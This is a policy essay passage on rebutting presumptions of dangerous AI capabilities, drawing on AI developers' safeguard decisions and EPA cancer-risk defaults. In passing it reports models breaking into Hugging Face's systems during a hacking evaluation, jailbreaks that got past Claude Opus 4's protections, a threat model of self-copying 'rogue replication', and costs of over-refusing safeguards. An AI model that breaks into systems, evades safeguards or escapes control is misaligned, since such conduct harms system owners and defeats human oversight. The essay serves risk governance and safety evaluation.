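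Other past gaps are probably too large to use. An evaluator who already lets a model reason and run code has removed the main cause of the Naptime gap, so a margin that included that gap would count the same improvement twice. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates how small shortfalls compound. If nine aspects of a test each preserve 95% of a model's performance, and their effects are independent, only 63% remains. However, four of the published comparisons behind this example changed the model as well as the setting, so part of the apparent gap is a difference between models. Gringras and Salahshoor also note that one aspect of a test can make up for another.

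A deeper problem is that nobody observes the whole of a past gap, because the record contains only the improvements people have found so far. A better technique next year would make some of the recorded gaps larger. This matters least for a rule about what attackers could do in the six months after release, because the assessor can look up what people achieved with older models in their first six months. It matters a great deal for published weights, where no such time limit applies.

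A forecast could fill part of the gap in the record. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* attempts one, though its authors admit it contains a lot of guesswork. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* recommends that developers also monitor how capabilities change after release. Choosing between a margin of 15 and one of 25 will still be partly a policy decision, as many of the defaults in chemical regulation were. A presumption that uses either margin can be rebutted, since some score would clear it.

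The test also needs tasks hard enough that models fail some of them. AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens per hacking task, which it acknowledges understates what they can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that their horizons can't be calculated. The limited test is useful for comparing models, but an assessor deciding on a release would need harder tasks.

### Limiting the presumption to a closed list

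A margin doesn't help when there is no test result, and a developer cannot test an unlimited number of abilities. The simplest remedy is to presume only the abilities on a list the regulator publishes before testing begins. The list can come from threat models, which describe who might use a system to cause harm, what steps they would take, and what help they would need from it. For example, a threat model for an attack on a power company might include the ability to get from an office computer to the machines that control the power supply.

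Evaluators already limit their conclusions in a similar way. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors for two threat models: the automation of AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside human control. That conclusion does not cover biological weapons. Under a closed-list rule, a developer would need a separate conclusion for each entry on the list.

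The strongest objection is again that the list may omit an unforeseen threat, and evaluators could not detect the omission from the test results. Barnett and Thiergart expect this problem to get worse as models improve. They suggest that models may develop abilities that evaluators had dismissed as implausible, or learn new ones by themselves after testing. A model that kept learning would have no fixed set of abilities to list. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the people who write the lists may also understand the systems less well.

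A regulator can reduce the problem by adding threats to the list when researchers or real incidents reveal them, and by requiring developers to test for them. But the list is still finite, and somebody has to discover a threat before it can be added, possibly by suffering it. A new entry also does little about a model whose weights are already public.

The objection therefore shows that a closed list leaves some risk uncovered, not that its entries are impossible to rebut. A regulator who thinks the uncovered risk is too great needs protection that does not depend on naming the capability, such as limits on who can use the model.

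### Inferring absence from a missing component skill

Testing each entry on a long list separately would take a lot of work, so assessors might use one result to settle several entries. A model that lacks a skill cannot do any dangerous task that requires it. For instance, many cyberattacks involve finding a flaw in unfamiliar software, and a model that cannot find such flaws would fail at every attack that depends on finding one.

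The logic is sound, but each premise can fail. A model that cannot find flaws could still help a criminal who has bought one, so the argument holds only if both the model and its user lack the skill. The task may also be possible without that skill, for example by tricking an employee into revealing a password. And the evidence that a skill is missing is itself a failed test, with its own elicitation gap. AISI has a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reports that no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million might have concluded that the models lacked a necessary skill.

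Weak skills are harder to reason about than missing ones. If an attack has three independent stages and a model succeeds at each half the time, it completes the attack in one attempt out of eight on average. Someone who makes ten separate attempts then has about a 74% chance of at least one success. A model that looks unreliable at every stage could still be useful to an attacker who can retry.

In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud (2024) describes working with a team at Anthropic to turn component skills into thresholds. They considered treating hacking as a concern only when a model exceeded certain levels of hacking, planning and social engineering ability combined. According to Duvenaud, the combinations became "a really big mess" that the team could not defend. This is one team's experience from 2024, but it suggests that failure at a component skill is the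 best evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability when the skill is plainly necessary and the model fails by a wide margin. A narrow failure is weaker evidence because the model might make up the shortfall through in-context learning.

### Inferring absence from related tests

An assessor can also judge an untested ability from a model's results on similar tasks. METR did something like this when its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed. From the model's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, so it did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research. METR relied on OpenAI for the scores and assumed that a model with ordinary results on other benchmarks has no extraordinary ability to automate AI research.

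Related tests can also show that a low score is misleading. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results on ARC-AGI-3, because the model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the poor results to the scaffold, which did not retain the model's reasoning or compress long conversations. An assessor who sees one result that differs greatly from the others has a specific reason to suspect the test.

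These inferences are reliable only if tasks have a reasonably stable order of difficulty. Bova and colleagues assume such an order in their model by placing every danger on a single scale. In practice, the order is less stable. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set, even though they do better on average. A modest average is therefore imperfect evidence that a model has no dangerous speciality.

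One version of this inference relies on a precursor, an easier ability that developers expect to appear before the dangerous one. For example, a model that cannot write a working exploit for a simple practice program presumably cannot write one for a well-defended operating system. The strongest objection is that a dangerous ability could appear without its precursor. Barnett and Thiergart argue that capabilities don't have to emerge in a predictable order, and that a breakthrough in training or elicitation could produce both abilities at once.

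Their argument is mainly about forecasting future models, where both possibilities are serious. If the precursor and the dangerous ability arrive together, developers get no warning. For a model that already exists, this doesn't weaken the inference, because a model without the precursor would lack the dangerous ability too. The inference fails only if a model can have the dangerous ability without the precursor. Assessors could look for such cases among older models, using harmless tasks of similar difficulty in place of the dangerous ones. If they found few, they would have a reason to drop the presumption for similar abilities when a model lacks the precursor. They would have no such reason for an ability that isn't closely related to any they tested.

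## Whether these presumptions block every deployment

Written out as premises, the critics' argument is:

1. The presumption covers every model.
2. No evidence can rebut it.
3. Nobody may release a model that an assessor presumes dangerous.
4. Therefore, nobody may release any model.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 2 holds only for some wordings of the presumption, such as a claim about every possible way of using a model. Even a presumption that a regulator made impossible to rebut would not stop every release if it covered only some models or allowed developers to release those models with safeguards.

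### Which models the presumption covers

A regulator could apply the presumption only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The European Union's AI Act (2024) has such a rule, and none of the critics' premises is true of it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. If the presumption stands, the developer has duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, but it can still release the model.

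Regulators can check training scale before anyone tests the model, but it is a rough guide to danger. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, write that thresholds based on training scale have significant limitations. One limitation is that developers can improve a model after training. Davidson and colleagues estimate that many of these improvements are worth a fivefold increase in training computing power. With one of them, a model trained with a quarter of the computing power set as the legal threshold could match a model above it.

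A government can also limit its attention to the leading models. In August 2026 the news site Semafor reported that the White House was asking developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release. People familiar with the plan had told Politico that it would exempt lower-cost AI software.

Nearness to a capability threshold could also trigger a presumption. Google set an alert level below its critical level for cyberattacks, and sped up its work on safeguards when Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed the alert level in 2025. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 under its 2025 rule for models not shown to be far enough below a threshold, but not to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation.

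A nearness trigger covers more models as models improve. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach 'High'" in cybersecurity. That is close to a presumption about every new model, but it applied to preparation and did not determine a model's rating. OpenAI still concluded that GPT-5.2-Codex, a model for writing software, did not reach High.

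### Safeguards in place of a ban

When an assessor presumes that a model has a dangerous capability, the developer can no longer rely on arguing that the model lacks it, but can still argue that safeguards will stop people from using it. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported in early 2025 that researchers expected developers to need the safeguards argument soon, because models were starting to pass tests for dangerous capabilities. Since then, developers have used this argument at least four times for models whose capabilities they were unsure about.

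Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without knowing whether it had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, such as tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic ruled out the need for AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) protections but could not rule out the need for those of the level below, ASL-3, so it applied them.

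In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for a High rating. The evidence was mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, chose ten hard questions that required extensive literature searches. The agent answered four, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts found that the agent supplied knowledge about as well as a specialist, but also made errors that could delay a semi-experienced person by months. OpenAI rated the model High because its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and several small gains could together push the agent past it without any single test revealing this.

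In February 2026 OpenAI made a similar decision about hacking. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes benchmarks for three skills that OpenAI had found in severely harmful past cyberattacks: discovering exploits, automating a whole attack and operating consistently. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all, so OpenAI could not rule out that it was High.

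On simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Their consistency scores were much closer, at 90% and 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so that gap is only about three attempts if it tested both models the same way. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex independently, reports in *Model Evaluation* that the model completed none of the company's multi-stage scenarios and seemed materially similar to its predecessors. Irregular describes the High rating as a "conservative deployment posture".

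The most serious case so far is GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI based its announcement on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model did meet the threshold.

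All four models went on release, with extra safeguards:

| Model | Main safeguards | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Software that blocks help with biological weapons; exemptions for vetted users; over 100 security controls, mainly to protect the weights | May 2025 |
| ChatGPT agent | Refusals of potentially dangerous biology requests; expert review of suspicious ones | 17 July 2025 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Monitoring of accounts; identity checks for people who often use high-risk functions; a weaker model for suspicious requests | 5 February 2026 |
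| GPT-6 Astra | More reliable refusals; monitors that can stop the model's actions; advanced hacking functions for selected testers only | From 3 September 2026 |

These cases show that a presumption need not stop a release, but they don't rule out the opposite worry, that developers will always find their own safeguards good enough. Newman and colleagues argue that society must learn to refuse some releases, and that companies should not decide alone what is safe enough. Outsiders may also be unable to check the safeguards. An online critique of the July 2025 release, *ChatGPT Agent*, objected that OpenAI's standard for High security was vague and that a claim to meet it was "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

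The blocking argument can also be made about safeguards. An assessor could presume that they will fail until the developer proves otherwise, and no finite number of failed attacks would prove it. Anthropic's testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's protections) for Claude Opus 4, and the company fixed them without claiming that none were left. On OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule that required perfect safeguards would therefore have stopped both Claude Opus 4 and Astra. OpenAI instead requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A developer can meet that standard, although the phrase leaves a lot to judgement.

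### What the safeguards cost

Safeguards are less disruptive than a ban, but they still burden people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic calls false positives inevitable in any system that screens requests, though it expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* predicted that the measures for GPT-5.3-Codex would affect a very small portion of traffic.

Even a low error rate can affect many people when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a monitor checks a million tasks a day, of which 100 are harmful, and wrongly stops one legitimate task in 1,000. It will stop about 1,000 legitimate tasks a day, at least ten for every harmful one it stops.

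Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards could slow, pause or stop work unrelated to hacking, including long-running tasks. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but if a business reaches the model through its own software, the task stops.

People who defend computer systems lose more, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to attack. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model would review code for security at launch but would not create exploits. Defenders often write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later, and acknowledged that its safeguards would at first cause more friction than it eventually intended.

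Precautions before release also take up developers' computing power and delay their research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company had also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It described the cost and delays to its research as great.

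The presumption about Astra caused only part of this. OpenAI linked the two-week pause to an incident in July 2026, when other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. But after announcing that it could not rule out Critical capability, OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. On 18 August a significant number of these and other projects had not yet restarted.

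If the presumption is false, these burdens bring little benefit. They are easier to reverse than the harm from an unprotected release, since a developer can switch safeguards off. Anthropic wrote that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. But removing safeguards later does not compensate a student who abandoned a project or a company whose flaw went unpatched.

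The critics are closer to right about models with published weights. Nearly every safeguard in the table depends on the developer running the model on its own computers, where it can watch requests, check identities and close accounts. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without any monitor and train away its refusals. The developer could remove dangerous material from the training data, but users could supply some of it again. A rule of "no release without effective safeguards" may therefore prevent such a developer from releasing the weights at all.

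If a rule also presumes that some future method will bring out a dangerous capability, no test run today can rebut that presumption. If the rule then requires safeguards that work against everyone who downloads the model, it bans open-weight release of every model it covers. The developer could still offer the model through its own servers, but researchers and small companies that need their own copy would lose access to it.

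### Whether strong precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more general argument in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) against a strong form of the principle, which forbids any step that might cause serious harm until someone shows that it is safe. He argued that this form gives no guidance, because it forbids inaction too. A government that holds back a new drug until it is sure the drug is safe protects some patients but leaves others untreated. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal.

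The same is true of Astra. If OpenAI releases the model's full hacking ability, criminals might use it, but if OpenAI withholds it, defenders might miss flaws that criminals later find by other means. Either choice could lead to serious harm, so the strong principle forbids both.

A presumption about a listed capability is narrower than the principle Sunstein attacked. It specifies one danger and one response, so it can block a release without also forbidding delay. The rule is therefore consistent, but it could still ignore the harm from delay. Sunstein thought that precaution usually seems to give clear advice because people notice some risks and overlook others, and a rule that counted only the harm from release would be an example of this.

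A better reply is that a regulator can compare both harms when deciding what the presumption should require. Sunstein himself accepted special precautions against catastrophic risks in *Laws of Fear* (2005), provided that governments also considered the costs of those precautions. For biological weapons, the comparison may favour caution, since a pandemic could kill millions and most users lose little if a model will not discuss how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The comparison is harder for hacking, because both releasing a model and delaying it can lead to successful attacks. Giving defenders access first is a reasonable response because it reduces both risks, but it depends on whether the developer can tell defenders from attackers.

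### Presumptions that turned out to be true

A model may stay under restrictions because no evidence could overturn the presumption that it has dangerous capabilities, or because that presumption is true. The restrictions alone don't show which reason applies. For Astra, OpenAI gathered evidence that the presumption is true.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the model attacked a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The company's experts supervised for safety but gave the model no ideas about where to look. After 29 hours, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran code outside the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal defences, so they asked the model to attack the official version. It succeeded in another 12 hours.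 It also found a way to take control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

Irregular's results for Astra were less clear. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Test conditions may explain some of the difference, since Irregular tested the model without access to the public internet, while OpenAI gave it web access and up to 64 helper agents. The two may also have defined "hardened" differently. The evidence for Critical capability is strong, but OpenAI, the model's developer, collected the most important part of it.

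Test results also mattered for other ratings under the same framework. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity but not Critical. In 22 tests based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally, Sol broke into one target and Astra into ten. Astra was rated below High for the ability to improve AI systems and below Critical for biology, where it fell short of the threshold on all four current tests. In one of them, the model had to predict which bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of which mammals. Its best score was 0.45, and OpenAI had set the threshold at 0.75.

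A strict assessor would not accept these results as rebuttals. OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound and admits that it had difficulty setting the marks for three of the four biology tests. Its presumptions can fail because the company accepts less than proof, and the company benefits when they fail.

Confirmation for Astra does not show that OpenAI was right about GPT-5.3-Codex, a weaker model held to a lower threshold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026) on the same day that the company wrote that it lacked definitive evidence. Altman presented a precaution as a finding, although nobody had produced new evidence.

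The presumption about biology is still unconfirmed. An OpenAI researcher quoted in Fortune (2025) thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without safeguards, even though he could not be sure it was dangerous. OpenAI made the same precautionary decision about GPT-5, and 14 months after ChatGPT agent it was still treating Astra as High only as a precaution. By then, the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models had found no significant benefit.

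OpenAI makes this presumption harder to rebut by counting each refusal to answer a test question as a correct answer. It does this to avoid underestimating models whose safety training causes them to refuse some questions. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% mark. A model that refused every question would score 100%, however little it knew. OpenAI could avoid the problem by testing a version that doesn't refuse, as it did in most of its tests for Critical biological capability.

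OpenAI names the kind of evidence that might end the presumption. It writes that further studies of whether the model helps people with real laboratory work "may ultimately change this conclusion". It does not specify how large those studies must be, or how small the benefit to participants must be, for OpenAI to remove the High rating.

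## How chemical regulators let evidence overturn a default

A regulator that adopts a presumption has to decide what evidence will overturn it, a problem chemical regulators have dealt with for decades. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats some chemicals as dangerous to people before anyone has shown that they are, and it has sometimes stopped doing so in response to evidence.

### Two assumptions about cancer

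EPA needs defaults because it can rarely observe the risks it regulates. Few chemicals have been studied in people well enough to measure the cancers they cause, so the agency relies mostly on tests in rats and mice. According to *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment*, part of the National Research Council's 1994 report, these tests can detect an effect only if it gives cancer to more than about 1% of the animals, but EPA may be concerned with a one-in-a-million risk to people. EPA therefore has to assume how risk changes between those levels and whether people respond as rodents do.

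EPA's 1986 cancer guidelines contained an assumption for each gap. EPA treated a chemical that causes tumours in animals as a cancer hazard to people, and assumed that people are at least as sensitive as the most sensitive species tested. It also assumed that at low doses, risk falls in proportion to the dose. If a low dose gives cancer to one person in 1,000, a thousandth of that dose gives it to one in a million, and only a dose of zero is free of risk. The main alternative is to assume a threshold, a dose below which the chemical does no harm.

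EPA assumed that the line was straight but did not claim to know it. Data and theory substantially supported the assumption, and no alternative had enough support to replace it for most carcinogens. The assumption also produced higher risk estimates than most plausible alternatives, and EPA preferred to err on the high side. The guidelines allowed departures from the assumption given "adequate evidence" that a chemical worked differently, but they didn't define "adequate".

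In a speech published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the speaker argues that what EPA calls "science policy" would more honestly be called assumptions. The speaker asks why a few weak positive results should count for more than the negative ones, and appeals to Popper's idea of falsification. The complaint about AI presumptions is similar. But an agency can adopt an assumption in advance and still give it up, as EPA did for a group of chemicals that cause kidney tumours in male rats.

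### Kidney tumours in male rats

The group included unleaded petrol, d-limonene (which gives orange peel its smell) and 1,4-dichlorobenzene, an ingredient of mothballs. Under the default, all of them counted as cancer hazards to people because of the rat tumours. Several were very important economically, so researchers studied in detail how the tumours arose.

The livers of male rats make a protein called alpha-2u-globulin, which the kidneys remove from the blood. The researchers concluded that the chemical, or something the body turns it into, binds to this protein. The bound protein builds up in the kidney as tiny droplets, which lead to cell death, abnormal cell growth and eventually tumours.

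Several findings supported this account. Female rats, which have much less of the protein, did not develop significantly more tumours, and neither did other species. The chemicals were not known to react with DNA, and short-term tests for genetic damage were generally negative. By contrast, classical kidney carcinogens such as dimethylnitrosamine bind to DNA and cause tumours in both sexes after short exposures. Researchers could not detect the protein in humans, so tumours that depended on it would not be evidence of a risk to people.

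In 1991 EPA accepted this argument for any chemical that met all its criteria. Studies in male rats had to show that:

1. the chemical increased the number and size of the droplets in the kidney's tubules;
2. the protein building up in the droplets was alpha-2u-globulin;
3. the kidneys had other damage typical of the disease, such as dying cells, mineral deposits and overgrowth of the tubule lining.

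When the protein alone explained the tumours, EPA would ignore them in deciding whether the chemical was a hazard and in estimating its risk. The chemical could still count as a carcinogen if it also caused cancer in another way. EPA presented its analysis at a public meeting, and its Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, endorsed the policy.

The toxicologist Ronald Melnick challenged it in 1992. He argued that the protein might only carry the chemical to the kidney, where toxic products are then released. The droplets would be a sign of this delivery, not the cause of the damage. People might have other proteins that deliver the same chemicals without forming droplets, in which case the rat tumours would be relevant to people.

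EPA's evidence had not excluded this, so the agency had not proved that d-limonene cannot cause kidney cancer in people. But it had found sufficient reason to stop treating the rat tumours as evidence that the chemical does, which meets the weaker standard in Ullmann-Margalit's formula for presumptions.

The advisory board rejected a similar argument about trichloroethylene, a solvent used to degrease metal. It causes liver tumours in mice, possibly because one of its breakdown products makes structures called peroxisomes multiply in liver cells. Human liver cells might be much less sensitive to this. After a workshop in 1987, the board called the causal link "plausible but unproven" and encouraged more research. Nobody had confirmed the cause of the liver tumours or the difference between species, whereas the kidney argument rested on a protein that researchers had been unable to find in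 people.

### The dispute over how much evidence is enough

The National Academies committee noted that EPA seemed to depart from a default when knowledgeable scientists agreed that the evidence justified it, but the agency had never published general criteria for doing so. Without criteria, officials could drop a default for political reasons, and nobody outside the agency could tell what evidence to collect. But if EPA applied criteria too rigidly, its defaults would become fixed rules. The committee wanted EPA to be more precise, but its members could not agree on a standard, so the report included two appendices with opposing views.

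Finkel (1994), in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, proposed that EPA adopt as its default the assumption that tends to give the highest risk estimates among those that knowledgeable scientists consider plausible. To replace it, a challenger would need "persuasive evidence", reflected in a general consensus of such scientists, that another assumption was now the most cautious plausible one. A company that wanted a lower risk estimate would therefore have to show that the default was no longer plausible. Finkel rejected proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" because a single dissenting scientist could then block a change. He also rejected "preponderance of the evidence" because he thought it would let defaults change too easily.

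He compared EPA to a traveller who doesn't know whether the airport queue will take 20 minutes or no time. The traveller allows for the 20 minutes because missing the plane is worse than waiting for it.

Two other members of the committee, Roger McClellan and Warner North, replied in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. They accepted cautious defaults as a starting point but called caution "an excessively high hurdle" as the test for replacing one. Scientists can seldom show that a model is implausible at doses too low for anyone to observe an effect. McClellan and North expected Finkel's test to discourage research, because new findings would rarely change the result. They preferred to let scientists weigh the alternatives and, where both were plausible, give officials both estimates. Officials could then choose the more cautious one and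 explain that choice as policy. In their version of the airport example, the traveller asks for probabilities: a normal drive of 30 minutes, a 20% chance of a delay of 10 to 30 minutes, and less than a 5% chance that the trip takes over an hour.

The two sides differ most when a serious danger is unlikely but still plausible. Suppose scientists think there is a 90% chance that a chemical is harmless at everyday doses and a 10% chance that it carries some high risk, X. Finkel would keep X as the estimate as long as the high-risk theory remained plausible. McClellan and North would report both possibilities with their probabilities. The whole committee agreed that assessors should not report only the average, 0.1X, which is wrong under either theory.

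Evidence can also reduce a risk estimate without settling whether any risk exists, as it did for formaldehyde. Many rats that breathed formaldehyde at 14.3 parts per million developed nasal cancer. A straight-line extrapolation from that result predicts 37 tumours at 5.6 parts per million, where researchers observed two, and 15 at 2 parts per million, where they observed none. They then measured how much formaldehyde reached the nasal tissue of rats, and later of monkeys, whose breathing is more like ours. With these measurements, the upper estimate of the risk to people at 1 part per million fell from 16 in 1,000 to about 0.3 in 1,000, while the lower estimate stayed at zero.

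In AI, Finkel's test would be hard to meet, because some way to elicit a hidden ability will often seem plausible. But it would not allow the kind of presumption that critics complain about, because an assessor could not keep the presumption just by naming a possibility that experts as a group did not find plausible. Finkel thought the evidence on rat kidneys would probably pass his test, even though Melnick disagreed. Finkel added that a scientific consensus can be wrong.

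### Chloroform and the court

The chloroform case raised a different problem, because EPA kept a default after its own analysis had contradicted it. Chloroform forms in tap water when chlorine, added to kill germs, reacts with organic matter. The law required EPA to set a health goal for such contaminants at a level that was expected to cause no harm and left an adequate margin of safety. If risk is proportional to dose, the only such level is zero.

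In March 1998 EPA said the evidence suggested that chloroform's cancer risk does not rise in a straight line with dose. Chloroform seemed to cause tumours only at doses high enough to keep killing cells, and the agency was considering a drinking-water goal of 300 parts per billion. In December it set the goal at zero. EPA still considered the science well founded, but wanted to consult its advisory board and others before departing from a long-standing policy. An industry group challenged the decision in court.

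In *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2000), a federal appeals court struck down EPA's goal of zero chloroform in drinking water. The law required EPA to use the best available peer-reviewed science, which the court read as the best available when the agency acted. EPA could consult its Science Advisory Board and change its mind later, but until then it could not act against its own findings. The court added that future evidence might always contradict present evidence, so that possibility did not justify rejecting the evidence EPA already had.

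This reasoning would also apply to an AI assessor who agreed that a developer had met the rebuttal standard but kept the presumption in case someone later found a better prompt. The ruling is a limited precedent, though, because the court was enforcing a particular law and EPA had already accepted the evidence. If the agency had found the evidence inconclusive, the court might have upheld the goal of zero.

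EPA later set the goal at 70 parts per billion, though some doubt remains about the mechanism. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) points out that EPA assumes something like a threshold for chloroform but acknowledges that it cannot rule out damage to DNA.

### The 2005 guidelines and the 2009 standard

In 2005, EPA replaced its 1986 guidelines for assessing cancer risk. According to EPA's *Notice of Availability of the Document Entitled Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005), assessors now analyse all the relevant evidence first and use a default only if a gap remains. Previously, they started from the default and asked whether the evidence justified leaving it. If assessors don't know enough about a chemical's mode of action, the sequence of steps by which it causes cancer, they still assume that animal tumours are relevant to people and that risk falls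 in a straight line as the dose falls. If the evidence fits both the default and another biological model, they report both results.

The guidelines also let assessors treat a finite set of negative results as evidence that a chemical is unlikely to cause cancer in people. Assessors may reach that conclusion if well-conducted studies in at least two suitable animal species find no cancer and no other evidence suggests a danger. Finding no cancer in one group of exposed people is generally not enough by itself, because other people might be more susceptible.

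EPA declined to write step-by-step criteria for using a default because it considered them neither possible nor desirable given the variety of chemicals and decisions. The National Research Council committee agreed that a checklist could not replace judgement, but it wanted clearer standards. It worried that reviewing all relevant evidence could mean reading thousands of references for one chemical, and that companies could reopen settled questions each time. One member also objected to contrasting data with defaults, because decades of data support many of the defaults. If a chemical has only a positive animal test, there may be no good reason to doubt the test, and so no gap in the data.

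Under the committee's standard, an alternative should replace a default when it is clearly superior, meaning its plausibility clearly exceeds the default's. This test is easier to meet than Finkel's, because a challenger doesn't have to make the default implausible, but stricter than choosing whichever assumption is more plausible, because a slight advantage isn't enough. For each default, EPA would also publish the scientific questions that a challenger must answer, as it had for rat kidney tumours. When an alternative was well developed but fell short of the standard, EPA would report its risk estimate next to the default's.

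The committee also criticised what it called "missing defaults", assumptions that EPA makes without stating them. One is that inadequately tested chemicals pose no risk worth regulating. With few exceptions, EPA applies this assumption in its programmes for air, drinking water and hazardous waste. In 1994 the agency had cancer risk estimates for only 51 of the 189 air pollutants Congress had listed as hazardous.

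Chemical regulation is therefore a better precedent for the AI presumption "Assume more capability than measured" than for "Presume untested capabilities present". EPA's defaults extend a test result, as the first presumption does. But EPA does not presume that every untested chemical causes cancer, so its practice offers little support for the second.

### What made the defaults rebuttable

EPA's 1991 criteria listed what to look for in the rats' kidneys, so a company could know before running those studies which results would count. The first companies affected had no such guidance because EPA wrote the criteria after most of the research had been done. An early challenger of a default may have to pay for evidence without knowing whether it will be enough.

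Because of the mechanism, researchers could answer a few specific questions instead of checking every way in which d-limonene might harm a person, which nobody can do. They could check whether the chemical produced droplets, which protein the droplets contained and whether people have that protein. The findings undermined the particular evidence behind the presumption, so EPA did not need proof that the chemical was harmless.

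EPA also kept the general assumption about animal tumours for all chemicals except those that met the criteria. If Melnick was right, the mistake affected one kind of tumour from a limited group of chemicals. A decision to disregard all rat tumours would have needed much more evidence and could have done far more harm.

The chloroform case suggests that overturning a default also requires someone outside the agency who can make it follow its own findings. Without the court, EPA would have left the goal at zero, at least for a time, even though the evidence had persuaded its scientists.

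### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI regulator could also write criteria in advance and decide about each model separately, but defining what each decision covers would be harder than it is for a chemical. The d-limonene molecule has not changed since 1991, so an old study of it still applies. A developer can update a model after release, and users can connect it to new tools, so the decision would have to rest on a claim about what one version of the model can do under stated conditions. Standard cancer studies in rodents take about two years. If tests of AI models took nearly as long, many models would be replaced before their developers could use a rebuttal.

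Users also learn from one another. Attackers can publish a method that works, and others can improve it. By contrast, nobody is trying to make d-limonene more carcinogenic, and the results of one rat study don't affect how rats respond in the next. A red team's failure to elicit a dangerous capability today is therefore weaker evidence about next year's attackers than a negative rat study is about other rats.

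This difference is one of degree, because the conditions in which people are exposed to a chemical also change. People may breathe it along with other pollutants, or encounter it as children, when they can be more susceptible. The National Research Council committee criticised EPA for often leaving such differences out of its estimates. Regulators have accepted negative animal studies despite these gaps, so uncertainty about future users doesn't by itself make a presumption about an AI model's capabilities impossible to rebut.

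The lack of a mechanism is a more serious problem. Regulators could rule out the rat's route to tumours in people because people lack the protein involved. Researchers have found nothing inside an AI model whose absence would similarly show that the model cannot help with a weapon. The nearest equivalent is the lack of a component skill, which evaluators usually have to infer from failed tests.

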